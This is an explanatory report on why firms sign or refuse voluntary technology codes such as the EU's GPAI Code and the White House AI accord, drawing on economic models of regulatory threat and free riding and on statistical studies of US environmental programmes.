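# Why firms do or do not sign voluntary technology codes, and what that predicts for AI

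## What a technology code is and what signing one does

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that a firm may accept or refuse without breaking the law. Governments, regulators and trade associations have drawn up such codes for data protection, cloud computing, online disinformation and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A firm may sign some codes and refuse others, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has done. In July 2025 Meta refused the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), which is for companies that develop AI models with a wide range of uses. According to Euronews (2025), Meta said that the code restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path ...". A year later Meta signed another EU code, on marking and labelling AI output (the AI content code), and the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, lists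 it as a signatory. In September 2026 Meta also signed a safety accord at the White House. An unnamed source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped to shape that accord.

The same company, under the same chief executive, refused one code and signed two others within about fourteen months. A general dislike of regulation can't explain that by itself. Part of the reason may be that signing has different effects under each code.

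The White House accord is a pledge, meaning a voluntary code that does not change how regulators or courts apply the law to the firms that sign it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four points concern internal controls and independent audits, and the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the accord a "statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

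Both EU codes are voluntary but tied to a law, meaning that a regulator accepts them as a way to show compliance with duties that bind firms whether or not they sign. These duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Meta still has these duties after refusing to sign the GPAI Code, but it gave up the legal benefit, which is any advantage a signatory gets in how a law is applied, such as simpler proof of compliance.

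Signing a pledge can still benefit a firm if it prevents a binding law. The strength of this motive is called the regulatory threat, which is the chance that such a law follows if too few firms act voluntarily, multiplied by what the law would cost the firm.

Firms can also sign in part. A partial signature accepts some chapters or commitments of a code and declines the rest, and codes differ in how finely they allow a firm to choose:

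- The GPAI Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the last.
- The AI content code has one section for companies that provide AI systems and one for organisations that use them. A firm may sign either section, but it cannot pick single commitments within one, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).
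- The EU's disinformation code contains 43 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each signatory names the ones it accepts in a "subscription document" and explains why any others are irrelevant to its services, under the rules in disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*.

Two platforms can therefore both appear as signatories of the disinformation code and have promised quite different things.

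Firms can easily leave these codes. A signatory of the GPAI Code may withdraw at any time. A firm leaving the AI content code is asked to send the Commission a letter from an executive as senior as the one who signed, and it then loses the benefits of signing. A firm leaving the disinformation code notifies the task force that runs it. Signatories of that code can also stay on the list and drop individual commitments if they give reasons. Whatever keeps firms in these codes must therefore be the legal benefit they would lose or the embarrassment of leaving.

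### Signing, complying and being checked

To sign the GPAI Code, a senior executive with authority to bind the company completes a form and emails it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". A list of signatories therefore shows which firms have said they intend to follow the code, but not whether they do.

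A firm that signs a code may not comply with it until later, or at all. The disinformation code gives new signatories six months to implement their commitments and one more month to file a first report. The Commission promised early signatories of the GPAI Code that it would presume good faith if they had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing. If a firm signs and never changes its conduct, its signature is symbolic. A firm may also decline to sign a code and still do most of what it describes, because the underlying law requires it or because the firm was already doing it. The number of signatures can therefore overstate or understate a code's effect on conduct.

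The codes differ most in who checks compliance. Accredited bodies monitor data protection codes, independent auditors examine the largest platforms under the disinformation code, and the AI Office monitors signatories of the GPAI Code. Under the White House accord, the companies are to have outside audits and a board-level committee is to review internal reports on their controls, but nobody outside the companies is responsible for confirming that this happens. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other".

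### The legal weight of a signature under three EU laws

Signing a code tied to a law can have stronger or weaker effects. The strongest is a presumption of compliance, which means the authority must treat the signatory as compliant until someone shows otherwise. A weaker effect is that the signature counts as evidence, which the authority considers alongside other information. Weaker still, auditors and regulators may use the code as a benchmark for conduct. Signing does not create a presumption of compliance under any of the three EU laws below.

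**Data protection.** Article 40 of the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) allows an industry association to write a code that spells out what the law's broad duties mean in its sector. A data protection authority then decides whether to approve the code. The code must provide for mandatory monitoring by an accredited body, which under Article 41 can suspend or exclude a firm that breaks the code. A firm may cite its adherence to an approved code as part of its evidence that it meets its duties, and under Article 83 the authority must take adherence into account when it decides whether to impose a fine and how large to make it.

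**Online platforms.** Article 45 of the Digital Services Act provides for codes of conduct on the risks that platforms create. The disinformation code has been one of these codes since July 2025. For very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), it serves only as a benchmark. Signing up to every relevant commitment can be a way to reduce risk under Article 35, and the audits required by Article 37 cover the commitments. The legislators wrote in recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that joining a code creates no presumption of compliance, but that an unexplained refusal of the Commission's invitation to take part could count against a platform.

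**AI models.** Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for the most advanced models, and Article 56 governs the writing of codes. A provider may rely on such a code to show that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with that standard would bring a presumption of conformity (Article 53, activeMind.legal). Signing a code counts only as evidence of compliance. The EU's legislators confirmed this in the July 2026 amendment to the Act, writing that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026). They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now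 assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

Most of the benefit of signing the GPAI Code is administrative. The European Commission (2025) told providers that it would focus on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

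The good-faith period covered the year from August 2025. It helped signatories less than its name suggests, because the Commission could not fine any provider of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, whether or not the provider had signed.

A provider that signs only part of the code gets this benefit only for the chapters it signs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Article 56(7), reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, expressly lets providers of less advanced models limit themselves to their Article 53 duties, which the transparency and copyright chapters cover. The Act does not provide for signing only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, but the Commission accepted it.

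### Liability for a promise that no law required

A pledge has no legal function, but breaking one can still have legal consequences under the general law against deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A company's claim to follow a code can meet this test if the company does not follow it, even if it was not obliged to make the claim.

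This creates exposure, the added risk of being sued, fined or shamed for breaking a promise that the firm did not have to make. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One of the charges concerned its claim to follow the self-regulatory code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an online advertising trade group that no statute had required Google to join. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, which barred it from misrepresenting its compliance with such programmes. For a first offence under section 5, the agency usually obtains only an order to stop, and penalties follow if the company breaks that order.

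Under Article 6 of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that a code binds it and then breaks a commitment in the code, where this is likely to change what the average consumer buys. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration.

That condition means a precise promise exposes a firm to more risk than a vague one. In the White House accord, the commitment to independent audits is fairly easy to check, because it depends on whether an auditor came. A promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to litigate. It is also uncertain whether deception law covers AI safety promises at all. The FTC would have to show that a promise about model testing, for example, mattered to the people who bought the product, and many of them may never have heard of it. Political will also matters, because a promise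 is less risky to break if the enforcer has other priorities. Section 5 still applies, but Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

### Which firms could have signed

The uptake rate of a code is the number of signatories divided by the number of firms that could have signed. The number of signatories is usually on a website, but whoever calculates the rate has to decide which firms could have signed, and that decision can affect the rate more than anything the firms did.

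For AI codes, the firms of most interest are frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The AI Act uses training computation to identify a similar category of models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A fixed threshold goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, and a model can pass it while being well behind the best.

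An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters (weights) so that others can run and alter the model. Such developers may have less to gain from the GPAI Code, because Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the article's documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu). To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

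The comparisons that follow use a panel of fifteen developers. Ten have their headquarters outside China: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Mistral. The other five are the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax. A company can be both a frontier developer and an open-weight developer, and several on the panel release both open and closed models. OpenAI has published the weights of some models but keeps its flagship models closed, Google offers the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini ones, and Mistral and Alibaba also release both kinds.

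The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows seven panel members that signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The uptake rate then depends on who counts:

| Firms that could have signed | Full signatures only | Counting xAI's partial signature |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 panel members | 7 of 15 (47%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
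| The 10 based outside China | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Fewer than half of the developers on this list signed. Leaving out the five Chinese companies, none of which signed, raises the rate to four in five. There is no general reason to leave them out, because the Commission invited every provider with existing or planned operations in the EU market, wherever its headquarters. The higher figure is still useful for measuring uptake among the American and European companies.

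An uptake rate is even harder to calculate for the AI content code. Any organisation that publishes certain kinds of AI-generated material in its work may sign, so the code's 266 signatories by 18 November 2026 include news sites, advertising agencies and a national bank. Nobody has a count of the eligible organisations, so one can calculate a meaningful rate only for a defined group, such as the panel.

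## Economic models of why a firm signs

Economists began modelling voluntary codes in the 1990s, when governments were asking factories to cut pollution that no law yet limited. They treat a signature as a business decision. Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, assumed that a firm joins a programme if it expects the benefits, discounted over time, to exceed the costs. Divided into its parts, the rule is that a firm signs if:

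legal benefit + reputational gain + sales gain + reduction in regulatory threat > compliance cost + exposure

Each term measures the difference between signing and not signing, so compliance cost covers only work that the firm would not otherwise do. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can promise to do so at almost no cost, while a rival may have to set up a new department to keep the same promise. A code tied to a law brings no legal benefit to a firm that the law does not cover. The reputational gain is the better opinion that regulators, investors and potential recruits form of a signatory, and the sales gain is the extra revenue from customers who prefer signatories. Exposure increases as the promise becomes more precise and as the enforcer takes more interest in it.

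The reduction in regulatory threat needs the most care, because a firm should count only the reduction that its own signature causes. Suppose a law would cost a firm $50 million, and the law's chance of passing is 30% if the firm refuses a code and 28% if it signs. This term is then worth $1 million to the firm. But if other firms' signatures have already lowered the chance to 28%, and one more makes no difference, it is worth nothing.

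The rule explains very little on its own, because one can account for any signature after the fact by assuming a large enough reputational gain. The models below are more useful because they connect the rule's terms to things outsiders can observe, such as the strength of the threat, the number of other signatories and the conditions of entry.

### Agreements under threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (working paper 1997, journal article 1998) starts with one firm and one regulator. If the two fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than the law's expected cost. If the law would cost the firm $10 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm will accept any agreement costing less than $4 million. The regulator can gain too, through lower administrative costs and the certainty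 of getting something. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

The threat determines how strict that agreement is. At a 10% chance of a law, the same firm would accept obligations costing no more than $1 million, so a regulator who still wanted a deal would have to write a weaker one. Many firms can therefore sign a code even when the threat is weak, if the drafters have made it lenient enough.

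Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how consumers create the threat of regulation. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see these cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign. If they do, consumers and firms both lobby, and the outcome sets a mandatory standard. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

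In this game, firms pre-empt a campaign only when consumers' cost of organising is neither too high nor too low. Suppose, for simplicity, that a law would be worth 10 to consumers. If a campaign costs them 12, they won't start one, so the firms don't need to do anything. If it costs 7, the firms can prevent it with a voluntary measure worth a little over 3, because the law would then add less than 7. If it costs only 1, the firms would have to concede more than 9, almost the law's full value, and they may prefer to oppose the law in the legislature. Pre-emption works over a wider range of organising costs when firms can coordinate their promises, as they do in a common code.

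Maxwell and colleagues also found conditions under which consumers who do not campaign do better than if they had. A voluntary cut reduces the mandatory cut that a campaign would win, but by less than one for one, so the total cut after a campaign would be larger than if the firms had done nothing voluntarily. Consumers who still decline to campaign must prefer the voluntary cut alone to campaigning for that larger total.

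This reasoning assumes that firms can't reverse a voluntary cut, for example because they have built it into their plants. AI codes don't meet that assumption, since signatories are free to leave and AI companies revise their safety commitments unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Campaigners have less reason to stop campaigning if firms can go back on their commitments afterwards.

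There is nonetheless experimental evidence for pre-emption. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. If lawmakers react the same way to AI codes, the last large developer to sign contributes much more than its proportional share to preventing stricter rules, and one prominent refusal can undo much of what the others achieved.

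### Free riding and the pivotal signatory

When a law fails to pass, every firm in the industry avoids it, including those that promised nothing. Segerson and Miceli noted that this could make agreements less likely when many firms are involved. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) worked out how many firms would still take part.

In one model, two factories each emit 10 units and earn 100. Cutting emissions lowers a factory's profit by the square of the cut. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will otherwise impose a tax that leaves each factory with 64. If both volunteer, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one does, it has to cut all 4 and earns 84. That is still better than the tax, so one factory will volunteer. The other then has no reason to join, because it earns 100 outside the agreement and only 96 inside.

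The logic is the same with more firms. Suppose ten identical firms must jointly supply 10 units of effort or face a law. If *k* firms sign, they share the work equally, so each supplies 10/*k* units. Each signer's cost is the square of its effort, or 100/*k*².

| Signatories | Units each | Cost to each | Worth it if the law's expected cost is 4 per firm? | Worth it if the expected cost is 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
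| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | No | No |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Yes, just | No |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.78 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 1.43 | 2.04 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

If the law's expected cost is 4 per firm, five firms sign and five free-ride, assuming that a firm signs when it would break even. Each signatory is pivotal, meaning that the agreement would collapse without it. If one left, the other four would have to pay 6.25 each, more than the law would cost them, so they would leave too. The first firm to leave would then face the law at a cost of 4 and gain nothing by leaving.

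If six firms sign, any one of them could leave and save 2.78 while the other five carried on, so the number falls back to five. A free-rider pays nothing while it stays out, so it does not want to become the sixth.

If the expected cost is 2, eight firms must sign, because with only seven each would pay 2.04. If it is 1, all ten must sign. If it is below 1, no firm signs, because each would pay 1 even if all ten split the cost equally.

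A weaker threat therefore produces more signatories, until it is too weak to produce any. When the threat has an expected cost of 25, two firms sign and do all the work. At 4, five firms sign, and at 1, ten do. Below that, none sign. For codes of this kind, a long list of signatories could mean that the threat was only just strong enough.

Dawson and Segerson proved the general version for identical firms. An agreement that meets the target is stable only at the smallest membership that makes it worthwhile. In their model such an agreement always exists, because the tax is certain and costs firms more than sharing the cuts equally would. A law that ordered each of the ten firms to supply one unit would cost each of them 1. All ten would have to sign to avert it even if it was certain to pass, and if it was only likely to pass, none would sign. So half an industry can free ride only if the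 law would cost firms considerably more than the code.

An outcome in which no firm signs can also be stable. In the ten-firm example, a firm that signed alone would have to supply all 10 units at a cost of 100. Dawson and Segerson expected firms to settle on the agreement in such cases, because it leaves none worse off and some better off. That seems optimistic unless a trade association or a government can get several firms to sign at the same time.

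Enforcement costs raise the number of firms needed. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, pointed out that even a voluntary agreement needs enforcement, and that members may have to pay for it. In the ten-firm example, if audits cost each signatory 1, an expected cost of 4 requires six signatories instead of five, and an expected cost of 2 requires all ten.

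The result changes again if signatories keep some of the benefit for themselves. In *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, Brau and Carraro (2010) found that no agreement forms when all of its benefits spill over to outsiders and the regulator has set no industry target. When signatories benefit more than outsiders, in most cases either every firm signs or none does, and the agreement needs a rule that it takes effect only once a minimum number of firms have joined. The lighter supervision that GPAI Code signatories receive is a private benefit of this kind. It doesn't depend on how many other firms sign, so the code can attract a firm even if it expects no others to sign.

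### Codes as clubs, and silence as bad news

Reputation is another benefit that a code can reserve for its signatories. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. In economics, a club supplies something that members can share without using it up and that outsiders can't have, in this case the programme's good name. Coglianese and Nash (2008) explain in *Government Clubs* that, according to this theory, a club has to attract members and also stop them from shirking, and what helps with one tends to hinder the other.

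Suppose membership is worth 10 to a firm if the public believes that all members behave well, and that behaving well costs 6. A sincere member gains 4. If half the members sign and change nothing, and the public knows this but can't tell which half, membership is worth only 5 and the sincere firm loses 1. It then leaves or stops behaving well, which makes membership worth even less to the remaining members. In this way, symbolic signatures can drive out sincere ones. A club can prevent this by checking its members and expelling the worst, but that raises compliance cost and exposure, which discourages firms from joining.

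Reputation can also push reluctant firms to sign, if observers draw conclusions from a firm's failure to do so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. For example, ten developers might have safety ratings of 1 through 10, one at each rating, and be able to prove them at no cost. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers rated 6 or higher disclose. Customers then assume 3, the average for those still silent, so the developers rated 4 and 5 disclose too. This continues until only the developer rated 1 is silent, and customers can infer its rating from its silence.

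The process can stop before every developer discloses. If disclosing costs a developer as much as two rating points are worth, those rated 1 to 5 stay silent. The argument also assumes that disclosure proves a developer's rating, and a signature proves little. A developer rated 2 can fill in the GPAI Code's form as easily as one rated 9. A refusal can also have explanations other than a low rating, so customers who accept Meta's stated reason for refusing that code need not infer that its models are less safe. Silence hurts a firm more where the law attaches a meaning to it, as the Digital Services Act does in its recital on unexplained refusals.

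### Larger rewards, stricter entry

Under the decision rule, giving signatories more should raise uptake. Coglianese and Nash argue that regulators rarely achieve this, because they make entry harder as they increase the reward. Their main evidence comes from three US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programmes.

The 33/50 programme of the 1990s asked companies for a short letter promising to reduce their releases of at least one of 17 toxic chemicals, by any amount. In return they received a certificate of appreciation. Performance Track, launched in 2000, gave members fewer routine inspections and some relief from reporting rules. Applicants had to fill in a 22-page form, have an independently assessed environmental management system and show a record of compliance. Project XL offered the most, a waiver of almost any environmental rule for a site that could achieve better results another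 way. Reaching a final agreement took 26 months on average, and in a study of eleven early projects the process cost businesses about $350,000 per proposal. Project XL had the fewest members and 33/50 had by far the most.

Coglianese and Nash give a political explanation for the pattern. An agency takes a risk when it rewards firms it is supposed to police. When the EPA proposed further relief for Performance Track members, environmental groups objected that the entry criteria didn't guarantee superior performance. The agency's inspector general later found that some members performed worse than their sector's average. An agency that expects such criticism will screen applicants heavily before it gives them anything valuable. In the decision rule, the compliance cost then rises by more than the legal benefit.

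The three cases alone can't establish this, because the EPA also recruited for them very differently. It invited about 8,000 companies to join 33/50, which may explain some of the gap in membership. But Coglianese and Nash found the same association across all of the EPA's voluntary programmes. If it also holds in the EU, a stronger legal benefit for signatories of the GPAI Code, such as a presumption of conformity, would have meant that developers had to do more than email a form to sign, and fewer might have joined.

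### Models of AI developers in a race

Formal models of AI commitments are mostly about whether developers would keep a promise of restraint. This also affects whether they sign, because a developer has less reason to promise restraint if it expects its rivals to break their promises.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a model of this kind to the White House accord. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The sooner a company builds AI that is better than human experts, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three companies.

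With Gan's numbers, a month of delay lowers a company's expected value by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because the company becomes less likely to win the prize. The company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, since its two rivals bear the rest. It will therefore accept the delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) falls by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a fall of 0.25%, because none would lose ground to the others.

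A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold under these conditions, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company kept the promise anyway, its rivals would cut the share of computing they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so its signatories gave up little of what they compete for, which may help explain why they signed. Its audits could still reduce risk by raising safety effort. In Gan's model, when every company devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, it would be 4.1%, partly because racing companies respond to safer conditions by racing faster.

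These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing company would accept a month of delay if it cut the hazard by only 1.7%, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires. The model leaves out customers' reactions and any law that might follow a broken promise. No company in it is pivotal in the way Dawson and Segerson's signatories are.

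In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more hopeful result for companies that can watch each other and respond. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both can hold back without any law because each expects the other to catch up or race if it does not. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable.

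Suppose, in their model, that profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety then means forgoing profit growth of 2% a year, so racing forever is better for the firms unless the effective risk of disaster is at least 2% a year. Restraint is also harder to sustain if a firm can build up capabilities in secret before it releases them. By this reasoning, a code that required developers to disclose their internal capabilities could make other promises easier to keep.

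*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler game with a similar middle range. Two developers who both work safely earn 59 each, while one who cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster happens. Both working safely is stable only if the chance of disaster is above about 51.5%, because below that, cutting corners against a safe rival earns more than 59 on average. Both cutting corners is stable if the chance is below about 92%. Between those figures, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public signing ceremony might help in that range even without legal force, because it gives each company some evidence of what the others intend.

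The pollution models above all treat a law as something firms want to avoid, but AI developers may sometimes want one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the second company can lead the first to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. But well-chosen requirements make the technology safer and both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Both would even pay for such a commitment. For a developer in this position, a law is a benefit rather than a threat, so it may sign a code in the hope that a law will follow. The White House accord, as Gan quotes it, allows that codifying its steps into law "may make sense".

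Penalties can supply a similar assurance without a general law. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions only for those who break it. This arrangement produced good outcomes in all the short-term races modeled, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes did harm. Exposure to penalties deters some firms from signing, but in this model it also makes a signature valuable to other firms.

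### Codes without a shared target, and what to test

Dawson and Segerson's result requires a target that the industry must meet collectively and a law that follows if it falls short. The 33/50 programme had a collective target, because its cuts of 33% and 50% applied to total releases and not to each company. The White House accord, the GPAI Code, the AI content code, the disinformation code and the data protection codes have no such target and only describe what each signatory should do. Under the AI pledges made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, companies even chose their own criteria, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out.

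No one can therefore calculate how many signatures would avert an AI law, or whether a given developer is pivotal. Legislators may have a rough number in mind, and they may care only about the best-known companies, which would give large developers a reason to sign that small ones lack.

The models give several predictions that one can check against the record of actual codes:

- For similar obligations, codes tied to a law should attract a larger share of the firms that the law covers than pledges do, because free-riders can't share the legal benefit.
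- Firms should sign where they already do most of what a code requires. Those that sign in part should decline the chapters that would cost them most or expose them to lawsuits.
- A weaker threat should produce vaguer pledges before it produces fewer signatures, if the drafters are free to adjust the text. With a fixed text and no other benefits, signatures should disappear once the threat falls far enough.
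- Famous companies should sign pledges more often than obscure ones, since their absence is easier to notice and does more to keep a law on the agenda.
- Codes that combine a large reward with demanding entry conditions should have few members.
- Signatories should leave pledges, or quietly stop complying, when the chance of a law recedes. They should be slower to leave codes tied to a law that still binds them.
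- AI developers should be readier to promise audits and tests than to promise slower development. If many frontier developers accepted a voluntary limit on speed and kept to it for years without a law behind it, that would count against Gan's model and in favour of Fudenberg and Koh's.

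## Statistical studies of who joined earlier voluntary programmes

Testing predictions like these requires comparing firms that joined a code with similar firms that could have joined but didn't. The best statistics for this come from US environmental programmes. A 1986 law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore list hundreds or thousands of eligible firms and use programme records to see which joined.

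A typical study starts with data on each firm from before the programme began, such as its size, emissions and history of inspections. It then estimates how the probability of joining changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. A simple comparison of joiners with non-joiners can't isolate one characteristic in this way, because the characteristics are correlated. Large factories, for example, tend to pollute more, and inspectors visit them more often.

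Estimates of who joined are more reliable than estimates of whether joining changed what a firm did. A company that already plans to close its dirtiest plant has a good reason to join a programme and take credit for the lower emissions. Researchers try to correct for this, for instance by replacing each firm's actual decision with the probability of joining predicted from its characteristics. The correction is most convincing when some factor affects the decision to join without directly affecting emissions, but such factors are hard to find.

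### Invitations and inspections in the 33/50 programme

The EPA recruited companies for 33/50, its toxic chemicals programme, in several rounds, starting with the largest polluters in early 1991. Of the 509 companies in that first round, 328 (64%) joined. The count of 509 comes from Innes and Sam (2008), *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. The other two figures come from Coglianese and Nash, who call the group the "Top 600" companies, but 328 is only 55% of 600.

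Uptake was much lower among the smaller polluters that the EPA approached later. Coglianese and Nash put it at about 13%, and count about 8,000 invitations and 1,300 members overall. Innes and Sam count 10,167 invitations and 1,294 members, which would put uptake after the first round at 10%. On either estimate, the largest polluters were at least five times as likely to join as the rest.

By Innes and Sam's count, 13% of the companies joined, and those companies produced 59% of the releases of the targeted chemicals in 1990.

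Innes and Sam studied 325 publicly traded manufacturers that the EPA had invited to join in 1991, of which 165 did. In the two years before the programme, 42% of the joiners had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act, compared with 10% of the others. Joiners were also larger, averaging 34,000 employees against 5,000. After allowing for size, emissions, industry and other differences, they estimated that a past enforcement action raised the probability of joining by 12 percentage points. Innes and Sam concluded that firms joined partly in the hope of lighter inspection.

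Officially, the pledge had no legal function, and the EPA promised members no relief from enforcement. Yet Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a firm's facilities by 26% or 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%.

The raw figures only partly support this. The share of members' facilities inspected at least once a year fell from 32% to 30%, while the share for non-members rose from 25% to 28%. But the average number of inspections per facility rose by the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam think this is because inspectors were concentrating on large firms in those years, which would hide the benefit of membership. They also inferred each firm's expectations from its past experience. A company that had recently faced an enforcement action might instead have joined to repair its reputation.

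Earlier studies had found that firms selling directly to consumers were more likely to join, as one would expect if customers reward firms for joining. Innes and Sam found no such effect once they took account of enforcement, possible boycotts and local environmental politics. They found statistically weak evidence that firms joined more often in industries where campaigners were organising boycotts.

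Researchers disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution. Innes and Sam credit it with cutting members' emissions by over 45% of their earlier average, mostly in the first year. But Coglianese and Nash cite Gamper-Rabindran (2006), which excluded two chemicals already being phased out under an international treaty and found no reduction in most industries.

### Regulatory threat and trade associations

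Metal finishers, the firms that plate and coat metal parts, faced a more definite threat of regulation than firms deciding whether to join 33/50, which was not tied to any single proposed law. The EPA proposed new limits on metal finishers' wastewater in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. At the end of 1997, the agency and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program, whose members promised specified cuts in water use, energy use and toxic releases by 2002.

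*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 member facilities with 134 non-members. It measured the threat to each facility by the share of its toxic air emissions that came from chemicals covered by the 1995 proposal. In the full sample, this share had no statistically significant effect on joining. Among the 166 facilities that had also reported their emissions in 1993, a facility whose emissions all came from those chemicals was almost 20 percentage points more likely to join than one whose emissions included none of them.

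Members of the National Association of Metal Finishers, which helped create the programme and promoted it, were 38 percentage points more likely to join than other facilities. Facilities in states with stricter environmental rules were also more likely to join. Unlike in 33/50, the number of employees and past penalties made no clear difference.

Over the whole period, Brouhle and colleagues found no significant effect of joining on emissions, but they did find that the threatened rule was associated with large cuts by both members and non-members. The second result is weaker than it looks, because they measured a facility's response to the threat by the change in the share of its emissions that the rule would cover. A facility that cuts those chemicals lowers both this share and its total emissions, so the two would tend to move together even if the threat had no effect. The sample also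 leaves out facilities that joined in 2000 or 2001 and most of the industry's small workshops, which did not have to report their emissions.

In 2003 the EPA exempted the whole metal-finishing industry from the final rule, after calculating that the rule would close half of the industry's independent workshops. Facilities that had never joined the programme benefited from the exemption as much as members did.

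Electric utilities had a similar reason to organise in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable permits for greenhouse gases. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the Climate Challenge programme with the US Department of Energy. The department said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility set its own target and could leave without penalty.

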